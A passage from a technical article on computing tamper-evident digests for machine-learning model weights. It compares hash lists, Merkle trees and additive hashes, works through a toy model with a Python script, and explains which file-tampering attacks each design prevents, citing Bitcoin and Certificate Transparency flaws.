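*Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (2018) points out that if a tree has k non-empty leaves, each level has at most k nodes that differ from the default. The saving depends on where the non-zero elements are. The table below compares the methods for PyTorch's example matrix, first with its 100,000 non-zero elements scattered and then with them grouped in 100 rows, 1,000 to a row. The tree uses 64-byte leaves in the first case and one leaf per row in the second.

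| Method | Steps if scattered | Steps if in 100 rows | Dense copy has the same digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical sparse procedure | 31,000 | 31,000 | No |
| Dense form as a stream | 6.25 million | 6.25 million | Yes |
| Sparse Merkle tree | Up to 1.7 million | 64,000 | Yes, with the same tree |
| Recursion to rows | 6.3 million | 68,000 | Yes, with the same recursion |

A sparse Merkle tree saves less than three quarters of the work when the nonzero elements are scattered, because few large regions are empty. When whole rows are empty, it saves about 99%, but so does recursion to rows, which needs to hash an all-zero row only once. The tree is therefore most useful when the empty regions are large but don't line up with rows.

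Everyone, including the publisher, also has to hash dense tensors with the same tree, leaf size and padding, because a digest from one pass over the data can't match the tree's root. With 64-byte leaves, hashing the example matrix from a dense copy without checking for empty regions takes about 25 million steps, four times as many as one pass. The hash of an empty region also can't include its position, which rules out BLAKE3's built-in tree. As with row digests, moving a non-empty leaf still changes the result.

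*GECKO* (2025), a system that associates digital certificates with regions of physical space, uses the same default value for empty regions of every size. This would be less convenient for tensors, because a program with a dense copy would have to find each all-zero region and substitute the default. With a separate default for each level, the program can hash the zeros normally and get the right result.

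### Choosing the form by counting

A publisher who needs only one digest for the whole tensor can follow a value policy with less computation. The program counts the elements that are not +0 and uses the canonical sparse procedure if its input would be shorter than the dense serialisation. Otherwise, it hashes the dense serialisation. This choice depends only on the values, dtype and shape, so the program always uses the same method for dense and sparse copies of a tensor.

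For the example matrix, hashing either copy then takes about 31,000 compression steps. A program with the dense copy still has to read all 400 MB to find the non-zero elements, but comparing numbers with zero takes much less computation than hashing them.

The tree is better for checking part of a tensor, because a short list of digests can link one leaf to the root. The list can omit default digests, since the verifier can calculate them. In the scattered example, this typically shortens the list from 23 digests to about 17. The same kind of list can prove that a region contains only zeros, so an auditor could confirm, without receiving the rest of the matrix, that a publisher pruned a particular block.

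## Combining named tensors into one model digest

Every tensor, dense or sparse, now has its own digest, but D = H(d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ d₃) still leaves out the names. The procedure below adds them in four steps:

1. Compute the digest t of each tensor, using any of the methods above.
2. Hash the name together with that digest, giving the entry e = H("named001" ‖ int(bytes in name) ‖ name ‖ t).
3. Sort the entries by the bytes of their names, and reject the model if two names are the same.
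4. Hash the sorted list: D = H("model001" ‖ int(number of entries) ‖ e₁ ‖ … ‖ eₙ).

### The toy model from start to finish

In the toy model, a.bias comes first in the sorted list, because the letter b (62 in hexadecimal) comes before w (77). The calculation takes seven hashes:

| Result | Input to SHA-256 | Input size |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ | a.weight in the tensor layout | 75 bytes |
| d₂ | a.bias in the tensor layout | 51 bytes |
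| d₃ | b.weight in the tensor layout | 99 bytes |
| e₁ | "named001", the length 6, a.bias, d₂ | 54 bytes |
| e₂ | "named001", the length 8, a.weight, d₁ | 56 bytes |
| e₃ | "named001", the length 8, b.weight, d₃ | 56 bytes |
| D | "model001", the count 3, e₁ ‖ e₂ ‖ e₃ | 112 bytes |

This Python script follows the table and prints D as 64 hexadecimal digits. A developer who writes the procedure in another language can test it by checking that it prints the same value.

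```python
import hashlib, struct

def H(b): return hashlib.sha256(b).digest()
def int8(i): return struct.pack("<Q", i)      # eight bytes, little-endian
def f32(*v): return struct.pack("<%df" % len(v), *v)

def tensor(dtype, shape, data):
    return (b"tensor01" + int8(len(dtype)) + dtype + int8(len(shape))
            + b"".join(int8(s) for s in shape) + int8(len(data)) + data)

def model(state):
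    out = b"model001" + int8(len(state))
    for name in sorted(state):
        t = H(tensor(*state[name]))
        out += H(b"named001" + int8(len(name)) + name + t)
    return H(out)

print(model({
    b"a.weight": (b"F32", [2, 3], f32(1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6)),
    b"a.bias":   (b"F32", [2],    f32(0, 1)),
    b"b.weight": (b"F32", [3, 4], f32(0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 7)),
}).hex())
```

The steps after the tensor digests take almost no computation. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 291 tensors and about 16 GB of weights, but the input to its final hash would be 9,328 bytes. Because the name has its own hash, a program can also rename a tensor and update the digest without reading the tensor again.

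### Tampering that each part prevents

Suppose a program skips the tensor digests and hashes all the values joined end to end, as gguf-hash does for its model-wide digest. An attacker can then move the boundary between neighbouring tensors. Take a network with one input, one output, three layers and the weights 1, 2, 3, 4, 5:

| | Layer x | Layer y | Layer z | Output for the input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
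| Original | [1, 1]: 1 | [2, 1]: 2, 3 | [1, 2]: 4, 5 | 23 |
| Altered | [2, 1]: 1, 2 | [1, 2]: 3, 4 | [1, 1]: 5 | 55 |

The attacker has edited only the file's header. The five numbers are in the same order, so their joined bytes have the same digest. Software that takes the layer sizes from the file will load either version. Hashing each tensor with its shape gives the two versions different digests.

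If the program hashes the tensors separately but lists their digests in file order without names, an attacker can exchange two tensors of equal shape without changing the model digest by swapping their names in the header, as with p.weight and q.weight in the add-on example. Sorting the digests by name would expose this exchange, because the two digests would change places, but it would not expose a renaming that keeps the same order, such as a.bias to a.bias2. In non-strict mode, PyTorch skips names it doesn't recognise when it loads a state dict, so the layer's bias would stay at its starting value. If that value is zero, the toy model's output for (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (26, 62) instead of (26, 63).

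Sigstore's root digest also leaves out names. *Add in-toto format as hash of shard hashes*, Maruseac's change to the project's model-transparency repository, applies the root calculation to file shards sorted by name and starting position. Two of the project's test models contain the same 22 bytes, one under the name "." and the other under "symlink_file", and both have the root 002d162f…. If signed test results identify a model only by its root, as ralphbean proposes, they could also apply to a copy of the model with a renamed file.

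The same tests show that an empty file drops out of the list. It has no shards, so it adds no digests, and a folder that contains only an empty file has the same root as an empty folder. A list of tensor chunks would omit a tensor of shape [0, 3] for the same reason. The procedure above avoids this by giving every tensor an entry, even an empty one.

The count in step 4 is redundant as long as every entry is 32 bytes and nothing follows the list. If a later version adds something after the entries, such as a digest of the configuration, the count becomes necessary to show where the tensor entries end.

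Sorting tensors by name does more to prevent false alarms than to prevent tampering. PyTorch lists a layer's weight before its bias, while the safetensors library writes tensors of the same dtype in name order, so without sorting, the digest could change after a model is saved and reloaded. The sort should compare names as plain bytes, which puts layers.10 before layers.2. Some programs sort numbers within names by value and would get a different digest. Deterministic CBOR also sorts by bytes, but it includes each key's length prefix in the comparison, so shorter names come first. A tensor called c.b would be last in the toy model's list under plain byte order and first under CBOR's.

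### Checking the list as a whole

A user with a correct manifest can still miss tampering by checking its entries one at a time. In *Add in-toto format with hashes of shards as subjects*, another change to the same repository, Maruseac gave every file shard its own entry in a signed statement. Maruseac warns in the commit message about general-purpose tools that hash a file and look for its digest in the statement. Such a tool can miss a renamed file, two files with exchanged names, two shards in the wrong order or a deleted file. Renaming and reordering don't change the digests, so the tool still finds each one in the statement, and it never looks up a deleted file.

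Sigstore's library avoids the problem by hashing the whole model again and comparing the new manifest with the signed one. Programs that check tensors need to do the same, because a program that only looks up the file's tensors in the manifest will miss deletions, and one that only looks for the manifest's tensors in the file will miss additions.

An added tensor can change the model's output. For Llama models, llama.cpp uses some biases only if the file contains them. If software handled the toy model this way, an attacker could add a tensor called b.bias with the values 1, 0, 0. Layer b would turn (1, 1, 1, 1) into (6, 0, 7), and the model's output would be (27, 67). The original three tensors would all pass their checks, but D would change because the list has a fourth entry.

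### Scheme version tags

The "model001" tag identifies the rules for combining the tensors. A later version of the scheme might remove the prefix "module.", which PyTorch adds to every name when it wraps a model for training on several GPUs. A state with the names module.a.bias, module.a.weight and module.b.weight would then give the same entries as the toy model does under the old rules. Without different tags, the two would have the same digest, although a loader that expects the toy model's names would find none of them in the prefixed state.

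Sigstore's root has no such tag. One of Maruseac's test folders contains ten small files, each of which fits in one shard, so the root is the same whether the library hashes whole files or shards. That does no harm here, since the data is the same, but a user can't tell from the root alone which method to repeat.

Users can't learn the scheme from a tag inside the hash either, because they can't recover the tag from the digest. The publisher should also write the scheme's name beside the digest, for example as model001-sha256. If someone changes that label, the user's program will apply the wrong rules and report a mismatch.

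### Two Internet-Drafts on identifying models

Two proposals from 2026 show how much a definition of a model digest can leave unspecified. Both are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which do not represent its consensus.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft dated 31 March, proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each output of the deployed model. It defines the digest of a small model as SHA-256 of the "concatenation of all weight tensors in canonical order". For a large model, the hash of each tensor becomes a leaf of a Merkle tree.

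The draft does not define the canonical order or explain how to write a tensor as bytes, and neither formula includes names, dtypes or shapes. Two programs that follow the text could therefore compute different digests for the same model. If they hash only the values, the small-model formula also fails to detect the moved boundary in the three-layer example. The draft calls each leaf of the tree a layer hash but computes it from one tensor, although most layers have several. It specifies a tree construction for the training documents but not for the weights, and sets no size at which a model counts as large.

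The signed record for the weights specifies which of the two methods the publisher used, but the later records for deployment and for each output contain the digest without the method. The verification steps compare the digests in those two later records with each other, but not with the digest in the original record for the weights. A careful verifier would have to add that comparison, and it would fail for quantised models, because the draft identifies them by a hash of the quantised file.

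The draft's stated expiry date was 2 October 2026, and there appears to be no revised version. Anyone using its chain of records could keep the structure and replace the weight digest with a fully specified one.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) handles the same problem better. This draft, valid until 6 January 2027, defines a signed receipt for one run of a model inside protected hardware. The receipt includes a model digest and an optional field that names the method used to compute it. The three permitted values are the hash of a single weight file, the hash of several weight files joined in order of filename, and the hash of a manifest. A verifier must reject any other value. If the field is missing, the verifier can compare the digest with a known one but cannot tell how to recompute it.

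All three methods hash files, and the draft forbids developers from adding their own methods. A publisher who wants to put a tensor-based digest in a receipt would have to leave the field out and publish the method elsewhere. Joining the files also leaves their names out of the digest, so the manifest is the safest of the three, provided the publisher documents its format.

### A flat list or the module tree

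The procedure above treats the model as one flat list, although its names describe a tree. In PyTorch, a model consists of nested parts called modules, and the dots in a name such as model.layers.0.self_attn.k_proj.weight separate the levels. A program can follow this tree and compute a digest for every module. If N(s, x) = H("named001" ‖ int(bytes in s) ‖ s ‖ x), the toy model gives:

A = H("module01" ‖ int(2) ‖ N("bias", d₂) ‖ N("weight", d₁))

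B = H("module01" ‖ int(1) ‖ N("weight", d₃))

R = H("module01" ‖ int(2) ‖ N("a", A) ‖ N("b", B))

D′ = H("modtree1" ‖ R)

The two designs respond differently when developers reuse or reorganise a model:

| Change | Flat list | Module tree |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming module a | Both of its entries change | A stays the same |
| Placing the whole model inside a larger one | Every entry changes, because every name gains a prefix | R stays the same and appears lower in the tree |
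| Adding an output layer beside a shared base model | The base's entries stay the same | The base's module digest stays the same |
| Inserting adapters into some layers | Entries change wherever names change | Digests change for the adapted modules and everything above them |

The model's overall digest changes in every row. The tree is useful to someone who also keeps the module digests, because they can confirm that two fine-tuned models still contain the same base by comparing one 32-byte digest from each. It also suits systems that load or replace parts of a model separately, a use that Red Hat gives as a reason not to sign a model as one block.

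Adapters are awkward in both designs. When the popular library PEFT attaches a LoRA adapter to k_proj, the original matrix becomes k_proj.base_layer.weight, with the adapter's matrices beside it. PEFT also adds a prefix to every name in the model, so none of the old entries in a flat list match. The tensor digests do still match, since they leave out the names. It is simpler to hash the base model before attaching anything, hash the adapter as a small model of its own, and then combine the two digests with one for the adapter's configuration:

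H("adapted1" ‖ D(base) ‖ D(adapter) ‖ H(configuration))

If a company serves twenty adapters on one base model, all twenty records will then contain the same base digest. Ollama (2025), a program for running language models on a user's computer, applies a similar idea to storage. Its manifest for each model lists the components by digest, and Ollama stores each component in a file named after its digest. Models with an identical component can therefore share one copy.

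For most publishers, the flat list is the better default. Weight files usually store complete tensor names and no tree, so a tree-based scheme also needs a rule for splitting the names, and that rule depends on the software that assigned them. If a publisher releases the names with their tensor digests, anyone can compute D or D′ from that list without the weights.

### Tied weights and duplicate names

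Tied weights appear under two names in PyTorch's state dict, but safetensors files usually store them once. To give the state dict and the file the same digest, the program can either list the tensor under every name the model uses or keep one name and drop the others.

Dropping names is risky if the program identifies tied weights by their values. Many models contain separate tensors that happen to be equal, such as biases that are all zero. A program that merges them would give the same digest whether the second bias is present or missing. It could look for shared memory instead, but a file doesn't record which tensors shared memory in the program that saved them.

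Listing every name avoids this. The program hashes the tensor once and uses its digest in two entries, so the extra name adds one short hash. Llama 3.2 1B uses the same matrix for its first and last layers, so this avoids hashing about 525 MB a second time. When reading a file, the program has to find out which names are missing because of tying. The model's configuration usually contains this information, and one of the safetensors library's saving functions writes it into the header.

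The resulting digest doesn't distinguish tied weights from two separate tensors with equal values. The model's outputs are the same in both cases, but further training would update the separate tensors independently. If a checkpoint will be used to resume training, its digest should therefore also cover the list of tied names.

Python's standard JSON reader silently keeps only the last of several entries with the same name, so a program has to check for duplicate tensor names while it parses the header, before the header becomes a dictionary. It should also compare names across all of a model's files, since two valid files can contain different tensors called a.weight. If the scheme removes prefixes, the program has to compare the names afterwards, because module.a.bias and a.bias would become the same name.

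### Tensors split across files and devices

Dividing whole tensors among several files doesn't affect D, because the program collects the names from all the files before sorting them. D also stays the same when different machines hold different layers. Each machine can compute the entries for its own tensors and send them, with the tensor names, to one machine that sorts them and computes D. For Llama-3.1-8B, the entries would take about 9 KB.

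Splitting a single tensor is harder. Some PyTorch training software joins the tensors of a layer into one long row and divides it equally among the GPUs, adding padding if necessary. For layer a of the toy model, which has eight numbers, this gives:

| GPUs | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 0, 1 | – |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 0, 1, padding |

If each GPU hashed its own piece, the digest would depend on how many GPUs the user used, so the program has to remove the padding and restore a.weight and a.bias to their original shapes before hashing.

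A program can hash a tensor split across several GPUs without gathering the whole tensor in one place. If each GPU holds a block of consecutive rows, the program can feed the blocks to one running hash in turn. If each GPU holds a block of columns, the program has to take a piece of every row from every GPU. For a 4096 by 4096 float32 matrix on eight GPUs, that means 32,768 pieces of 2 KiB each, which have to be hashed in order, so the GPUs can't hash them in parallel.

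A publisher who expects this arrangement can make the split part of the scheme. For example, the rule could always divide this matrix into eight blocks of 512 columns, hash each block, and then hash the eight digests in order with the header. With one, two, four or eight GPUs, each GPU would then hold whole blocks, and the matrix's digest would be the same in every case. A user with three GPUs would have to move some columns between them before hashing.

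GPUs often also hold full copies of small tensors. The list should contain each of these tensors once, but the program should hash every copy and stop if the digests differ, since the GPUs would then be running with different weights.

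## Choosing between a hash list, a Merkle tree and an additive hash

The digest D comes from a hash list with one entry for each named tensor. A Merkle tree combines the same entries in pairs, and an additive hash adds them up. Well-designed versions of all three detect a change to any tensor. They differ in how much work an update takes and how much data someone needs to check one tensor or find a changed one.

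The examples below use a model with 300 tensors, about as many as Llama-3.1-8B has.

### Hash lists

A hash list of 300 entries at 32 bytes each takes 9,600 bytes. A user who has only D needs the other 299 entries to check one tensor. The user computes that tensor's entry, inserts it at its position in the list, hashes the list and compares the result with D. Comparing the entries with a full reference list also shows which tensor has changed.

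After an edit to one tensor, the program replaces one entry in the hash list and hashes the list again, which takes 151 SHA-256 compression steps. Hashing the edited tensor itself takes about 860,000 steps for an average tensor in Llama-3.1-8B, which holds about 55 MB.

### Binary Merkle trees

In a Merkle tree, the entries are the leaves, and each inner node is the digest of its children. Let P(x, y) = H("mtnode01" ‖ x ‖ y). For the toy model:

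P₁ = P(e₁, e₂)

R = P(P₁, e₃)

D″ = H("mktree01" ‖ int(3) ‖ R)

R is the root, and the last hash combines it with the number of leaves. To show that a.bias belongs to the model, a publisher sends an inclusion proof containing e₂, e₃ and the count. The user computes e₁ from the tensor and its name, combines it with e₂ and then with e₃, hashes the result with the count and compares the final digest with D″. The proof for b.weight needs only one digest, P₁.

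For larger trees, the program needs a rule for dividing the leaves. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives one for public logs of website certificates. The left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the number of leaves, and the right branch takes the rest. The program then divides each branch the same way. With 300 tensors, the left branch has 256 leaves and the right has 44. A proof for any of the first 256 tensors contains nine digests, or 288 bytes, while a proof for any of the last four contains only five.

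Once the entries are ready, building the tree takes 599 compression steps, four times as many as the list, but updating it after an edit takes only 19. To update it this quickly, the program has to keep all the inner nodes as well as the leaves, about 19 KB in total.

Two people with complete trees can find a changed tensor by comparing the roots, then the nodes below them, and following the branch that differs. For one change, this requires sending up to 18 digests, or 576 bytes, but in nine sequential exchanges. Over a network, sending the 9,600-byte hash list once would probably be faster.

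### When a short proof matters

Someone who loads a model needs all of its tensors, so short proofs for single tensors save nothing. Separate proofs for all 300 tensors would take 83 KB, and the hash list is smaller than the proofs for anyone who checks more than 33 tensors. Sending shared digests only once would raise that threshold. Ali and Cassioli, who built a tree over the tensors of a model, acknowledge that a signed flat list would find a changed tensor equally well. They call the tree's advantage modest at the scale of their tests, which went up to 80 tensors.

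A short proof becomes useful when the list is long and the user needs only a little of it. For a 16 GB model:

| Leaves | Number | Hash list | Inclusion proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensors | 300 | 9.6 KB | 288 bytes |
| 1 MiB chunks | 15,259 | 488 KB | 448 bytes |
| 4 KiB chunks | 3.9 million | 125 MB | 704 bytes |

Downloading 125 MB of digests first would be wasteful for a device that fetches a few chunks of a large model on demand, or for a judge who holds only the root and has to settle a dispute over one tensor.

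Web browsers are in this position too, because each visit to a website involves one certificate out of a very large number. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes certificates with this kind of public logging built in. Signatures that resist quantum computers are large, and a browser with up-to-date information could do without them for older certificates.

For a publisher whose users download whole models, a signed list of tensor entries is enough.

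### Trees that follow a tensor's shape

Hashing a tensor recursively along its dimensions also produces a Merkle tree. Each slice is a node, and the size of the next dimension determines how many children it has. In a.weight, the matrix has two children and each row has three.

A proof has to include the digests of all the siblings at every level. To prove the 4 in a.weight, a publisher sends the digest of the first row and the digests of the 5 and the 6. When hashing recurses down to scalars, a proof for a tensor of shape [n₁, …, nₖ] needs (n₁ − 1) + … + (nₖ − 1) digests and the header. If every node has B children, a tree with n leaves needs about (B − 1) × log_B n digests, the formula given in *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026).

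One long dimension can therefore make a proof very large, as these trees with 65,536 leaves show:

| Branching | Digests in a proof | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at each of 16 levels | 16 | 512 bytes |
| 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 | 60 | 1.9 KB |
| 256 × 256 | 510 | 16 KB |
| 2 × 32,768 | 32,768 | 1 MiB |

For a 4096 by 4096 float32 matrix hashed by rows, the proof for one row contains 4,095 digests and takes eight times as much space as the row.

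In a module tree, the proof size also varies between tensors. In Llama-3.1-8B, a proof for one layer's k_proj.weight needs 40 digests, 31 of them for the other layers. A proof for the output matrix, lm_head.weight, needs only one because the matrix is near the top of the tree.

A program can keep these natural units and still produce short proofs by building a small binary tree over the children of each node. The proof for a row of the example matrix then shrinks to 12 digests, or 384 bytes, and hashing the matrix takes about 0.6% more steps.

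### An inner node passed off as a leaf

Suppose a program splits a float32 tensor into 64-byte chunks and builds a binary tree without tags. Each leaf is the hash of a chunk, and each inner node is the hash of two joined digests, which together are also 64 bytes long, so nothing distinguishes one kind of input from the other.

A dishonest publisher can exploit this by preparing two chunks, F and G, that are not in the model. The publisher joins their digests and stores the 64 bytes as 16 weights where they do no harm, such as in the row of a token that never occurs. The root is correct for this model, but the publisher can also produce a proof that F belongs to it by treating those 16 weights as an inner node with F and G below it. The proof is one level too long, but every hash in it is correct, so a user who doesn't know the depth of the tree will accept it.

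Bitcoin's tree of transactions has the same weakness. *Weaknesses in Bitcoin’s Merkle Root Construction* (2019) describes how an attacker could convince a light client, which checks proofs without downloading whole blocks, that a fake transaction had taken place. The attacker would need a valid 64-byte transaction whose second half equals the hash of the fake one. Finding it would take about 2^81 attempts, and funding it would take another 2^40. Two other analyses estimate the work at 2^72 and 2^60. An attack on untagged weights would be much easier because any 64 bytes are valid float32 numbers, so no search is necessary.

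Certificate Transparency prevents this by putting the byte 00 before the data of each leaf and 01 before the children of each inner node. Its original specification, RFC 6962, included this rule, and Laurie and colleagues kept it in the replacement. The tags "named001" and "mtnode01" do the same in the toy model's tree. The leaf count in D″ adds another check, since the count and a leaf's position determine the correct length of its proof.

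### The duplicated last node

Bitcoin builds its tree level by level and, when a level has an odd number of nodes, pairs the last one with itself. If N(x, y) is the hash of two joined nodes, the leaves (a, b, c) give:

N(N(a, b), N(c, c))

The leaves (a, b, c, c) give the same root as (a, b, c). Voight (2012) disclosed this fault, CVE-2012-2459, in *Full Disclosure* once at least 80% of the Bitcoin network was protected against it. The fault can also affect longer runs of leaves. For example, six transactions have the same root as a list of eight that repeats the fifth and sixth. Tagging leaves and nodes doesn't help, because the tags are correct in both trees.

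An attacker could take a valid block, repeat its last transaction and send the result to other computers on the network. Those computers would reject the altered block because it spends the same money twice, and remember its hash as invalid. The genuine block has the same hash, so they would then reject it too. Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities* reports no known use of this attack before the developers fixed it. But a 2016 release allowed a variant of the attack after developers removed a check that looked redundant, and another variant became known in 2023.

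Bitcoin has kept its tree, so its software looks for pairs of identical nodes and rejects any block whose transactions could have been duplicated this way. *Btc-verified* (ProofOfKeags, 2026) proves in Lean, a proof-checking language, that with this check each root identifies one tree, unless someone finds a collision in SHA-256. The proof covers a model of Bitcoin's algorithm, so a mistake in the C++ code could still bring the fault back.

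Certificate Transparency's rule avoids the problem because it never duplicates a node. With three leaves, c joins the tree one level higher, as b.weight does in the toy model.

### Unique names as a remedy

Ali and Cassioli's tree still pairs an odd node with itself, so for the toy model, the list (a.bias, a.weight, b.weight, b.weight) would have the same root as the original. But each leaf includes the tensor's name, so a program that rejects duplicate names would reject this list.

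Unique names and separate tags for leaves and nodes together remove the fault completely. The tags show where each branch ends when the tree is read from the root down. If a node has two identical children, one must be padding, because two different parts of the list can't contain the same names. Each root therefore corresponds to only one list, unless there is a collision in the hash function.

Failing to reject duplicates would do little harm to a user who loads the model, because the repeated entry must have the same data as well as the same name. A model hub could still repeat Bitcoin's mistake. If an attacker uploads a copy with a repeated entry, and the hub rejects it and blocks its root, the hub will also block the genuine model, which has the same root. The hub should block the digest of the uploaded file instead.

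The rows or chunks of a tensor have no names, so using them as leaves can give two different tensors the same root. If the three rows of b.weight are the leaves and the hash omits the shape, a [4, 4] matrix that repeats the last row has the same root. Including the header or the row numbers prevents this. A new scheme might as well use Certificate Transparency's rule, which takes no extra work and doesn't depend on a separate check.

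### Conditions for a sound tree

*Sufficient conditions for sound tree and sequential hashing modes*, by Bertoni, Daemen and colleagues, sets out three conditions for hashing safely in a tree, similar to those in the BLAKE3 specification. A tree without tags fails the first, tree-decodability, because its shape is ambiguous. Bitcoin's duplicated node violates the second, message-completeness, because the finished tree doesn't show whether there were three leaves or four. The third, final-node separability, requires that the input to the final hash can't also be the input to an inner one.

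Bertoni and colleagues prove that a tree meeting all three conditions is as strong as its digest length allows. If the underlying hash function behaves like a random one with n-bit digests, an attacker who computes q hashes has an advantage of at most q²/2^(n+1) in distinguishing the tree hash from an ideal hash function. For 256-bit digests and 2^64 hashes, this bound is 2^−129.

Certificate Transparency's tree does not meet the last condition, because the root for the leaves (a, b) is also an inner node in the tree for (a, b, c). This doesn't let two different lists have the same root, but it would make P₁ in the toy model also the root of a smaller model containing only layer a. The last hash in D″ prevents this because only the top of a tree has the tag "mktree01".

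### Adding digests together

An additive hash combines the entries by addition, so the program can update the total without going through the others. In LtHash, a function h expands each entry into 1,024 numbers of 16 bits, or 2,048 bytes in all. The program adds these lists position by position and discards anything that overflows 16 bits:

L = h(e₁) + h(e₂) + … + h(eₙ) mod 2¹⁶

If an entry changes from e to e*, the new total is:

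L* = L − h(e) + h(e*)

The example below uses invented values and only two numbers per entry instead of 1,024:

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| h(a.bias) | 40,000 | 12 |
| h(a.weight) | 30,000 | 65,000 |
| h(b.weight) | 10 | 700 |
| Total mod 65,536 | 4,474 | 176 |
| h(b.weight) after an edit | 500 | 100 |
| New total | 4,964 | 65,112 |

The program computes the new total by subtracting 10 and 700 from the old one and adding 500 and 100. Adding up the three current entries from scratch gives the same result.

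Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes how the company uses LtHash for a configuration database with copies on many machines. The machines pass updates to one another, so each has to check that the others haven't altered the updates. With LtHash, a machine can apply an update, adjust its total and compare it with the total the central distributor signed. It doesn't need to read the rest of the database or keep a Merkle tree in memory.

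Since addition ignores order, each item has to include its name or position. Facebook adds the row number to each database row before hashing it, and Gan and Ghodsi do the same with the blocks of a model in Sentry. The entries of a named tensor already include the name, so the program doesn't need to sort them.

Repeated items can also make an additive hash collide. The documentation for *lthash-rs*, a Rust implementation, warns that adding the same input 2^16 times produces a trivial collision, because every number in the total returns to its starting value. If a program hashed the rows of an embedding matrix without including their row numbers, adding 65,536 identical rows would leave the total unchanged.

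LtHash can't produce inclusion proofs. Supplying the sum of the other entries' hashes doesn't prove that entry x belongs to a model with total L, because a publisher can compute L − h(x) for any x, including one that was never in the model. The total also doesn't show which tensor changed, so finding it still requires the list of entries.

### Why the total takes 2,048 bytes

Adding ordinary 32-byte digests would be unsafe, because an attacker can adjust many tensors at once until the sum matches the original model's. The attack is easiest if the program combines the digests with XOR. An attacker could replace one of 300 tensors with a backdoored version, then prepare two harmless variants of each of the other 299, perhaps by flipping the lowest bit of one weight. Switching between a tensor's two variants flips a known set of bits in the combined digest. The attacker can then find which variants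 to use by solving 256 linear equations, one for each bit of the digest, in 299 unknowns, which takes a laptop under a second.

The carries between bits in ordinary addition block this shortcut, but some attacks are still faster than brute force. *SHARCS vs. SWIFFT* (Bernstein, 2008) estimates that finding a collision in a B-bit sum of 16 terms takes about 2^(B/7) time on a circuit of size about 2^(B/7). For 256 bits, that is about 2^37, compared with 2^128 attempts for a collision in SHA-256.

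LtHash therefore uses a much longer total. *SIMD-0215*, a proposal to use LtHash for all accounts on the Solana blockchain, states that 2,048 bytes provide 128-bit security, which matches the collision resistance of SHA-256. It cites the analysis in *Securing Update Propagation with Homomorphic Hashing* (Lewi, Kim and colleagues, 2019). Additive hashes based on elliptic curves are also secure but, according to the proposal, 10 to 100 times slower.

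A publisher can hash the 2,048-byte total with SHA-256 to get a 32-byte digest, but the program has to keep the full total to make updates.

### The costs side by side

This table compares the three structures for 300 tensors. It counts only the steps after the program has computed the entries, and assumes LtHash uses BLAKE3 to expand them.

| | Hash list | Binary Merkle tree | LtHash |
|---|---|---|---|
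| Build | 151 steps | 599 steps | 9,600 steps |
| Update one tensor | 151 steps | Up to 19 steps | 64 steps |
| Data to keep for updates | 9.6 KB | 19 KB | 2 KB and the old entry |
| Prove one tensor | 9.6 KB | Up to 288 bytes | Not possible |
| Find one changed tensor | Compare 9.6 KB | Compare up to 576 bytes | Not possible |

All the step counts are tiny compared with the 860,000 steps for an average tensor, so speed is no reason to prefer one structure over another for this kind of model.

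A Merkle tree or an additive hash saves work over a hash list when a table has very many small parts and only a few change at a time, as in some recommendation systems, whose embedding matrices have millions of rows. With 10 million rows, a hash list takes 5 million steps to update after one row changes. A Merkle tree takes about 50 steps but needs 640 MB for its nodes. LtHash still takes 64 steps and needs 2 KB, as long as the program has the old row when it makes the change. In most training, every tensor changes at every iteration, so neither a tree nor an additive hash saves any work.

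### Terkle trees

In an ordinary Merkle tree, a proof must include all of a node's siblings, because checking a hash requires its whole input. A vector commitment is a short value that represents a list and lets the list's owner prove any one element without sending the others. Verkle trees use vector commitments instead of hashes, so a node can have many children without making the proofs much longer. Baser and colleagues extend this idea with their Terkle trees, which arrange each node's children in a grid with several dimensions.

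The commitment represents the grid as a polynomial. Counting rows and columns from 1, the formula f(X, Y) = 3X + Y − 3 gives every element of a.weight. To prove that the element in row 2 and column 3 is 6, the prover subtracts 6 and rewrites the result:

f(X, Y) − 6 = 3 × (X − 2) + 1 × (Y − 3)

The right side is zero when X = 2 and Y = 3, so f must equal 6 there. No such equation exists for any other claimed value. The prover sends points on an elliptic curve instead of the polynomials themselves. The commitment is one point, which represents f at a secret position, and the proof contains one point for each dimension, here representing the quotients 3 and 1. The verifier can check the equation at the secret position without knowing where it is.

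Someone has to choose that position and then destroy the record of it. Anyone who kept that record could prove false values, so Baser and colleagues require a trusted setup, which one honest party or a group can carry out. In their tests, the setup produced an 80.6 MB file of public parameters.

The comparison covered trees with 64 children per node and up to 16.8 million leaves. Terkle trees were up to 29 times faster to build than Verkle trees and up to 67 times faster at producing proofs, although Merkle trees were faster still at both. Checking a proof took about 12 milliseconds with a Terkle tree, 63 milliseconds with a Verkle tree and 17 seconds with a Merkle tree.

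The Merkle figure is hard to explain by hashing alone, because checking a proof in the largest tree, which contains 252 digests, should take only about 130 SHA-256 compression steps, or microseconds. Using 64 children per node also puts Merkle trees at a disadvantage. The proof takes up about 8 KB, while a binary tree with the same number of leaves needs only 24 digests, or 768 bytes. Baser and colleagues note that Terkle trees, by contrast, become less efficient when each node has few children.

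Baser and colleagues designed their system to check a model's computations, so it commits to the tensors that the model produces while it runs. For LLaMA2-13B, the verifier receives 880 bytes per run, and the provider's work takes 0.97% longer. The commitments also let a verifier check linear relations between tensors without seeing them, which ordinary hashes don't allow. A publisher who only needs to prove that one of 300 weight tensors belongs to a model can use a 288-byte Merkle proof, which requires no trusted setup.

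## Making the computation fast enough to run at every load

Nearly all the computation goes into hashing the weights, whichever structure combines the digests. People are unlikely to run a check at every load if it adds several minutes each time, so the aim is to hash the weights about as fast as the computer can load them.

### Reading, copying and hashing

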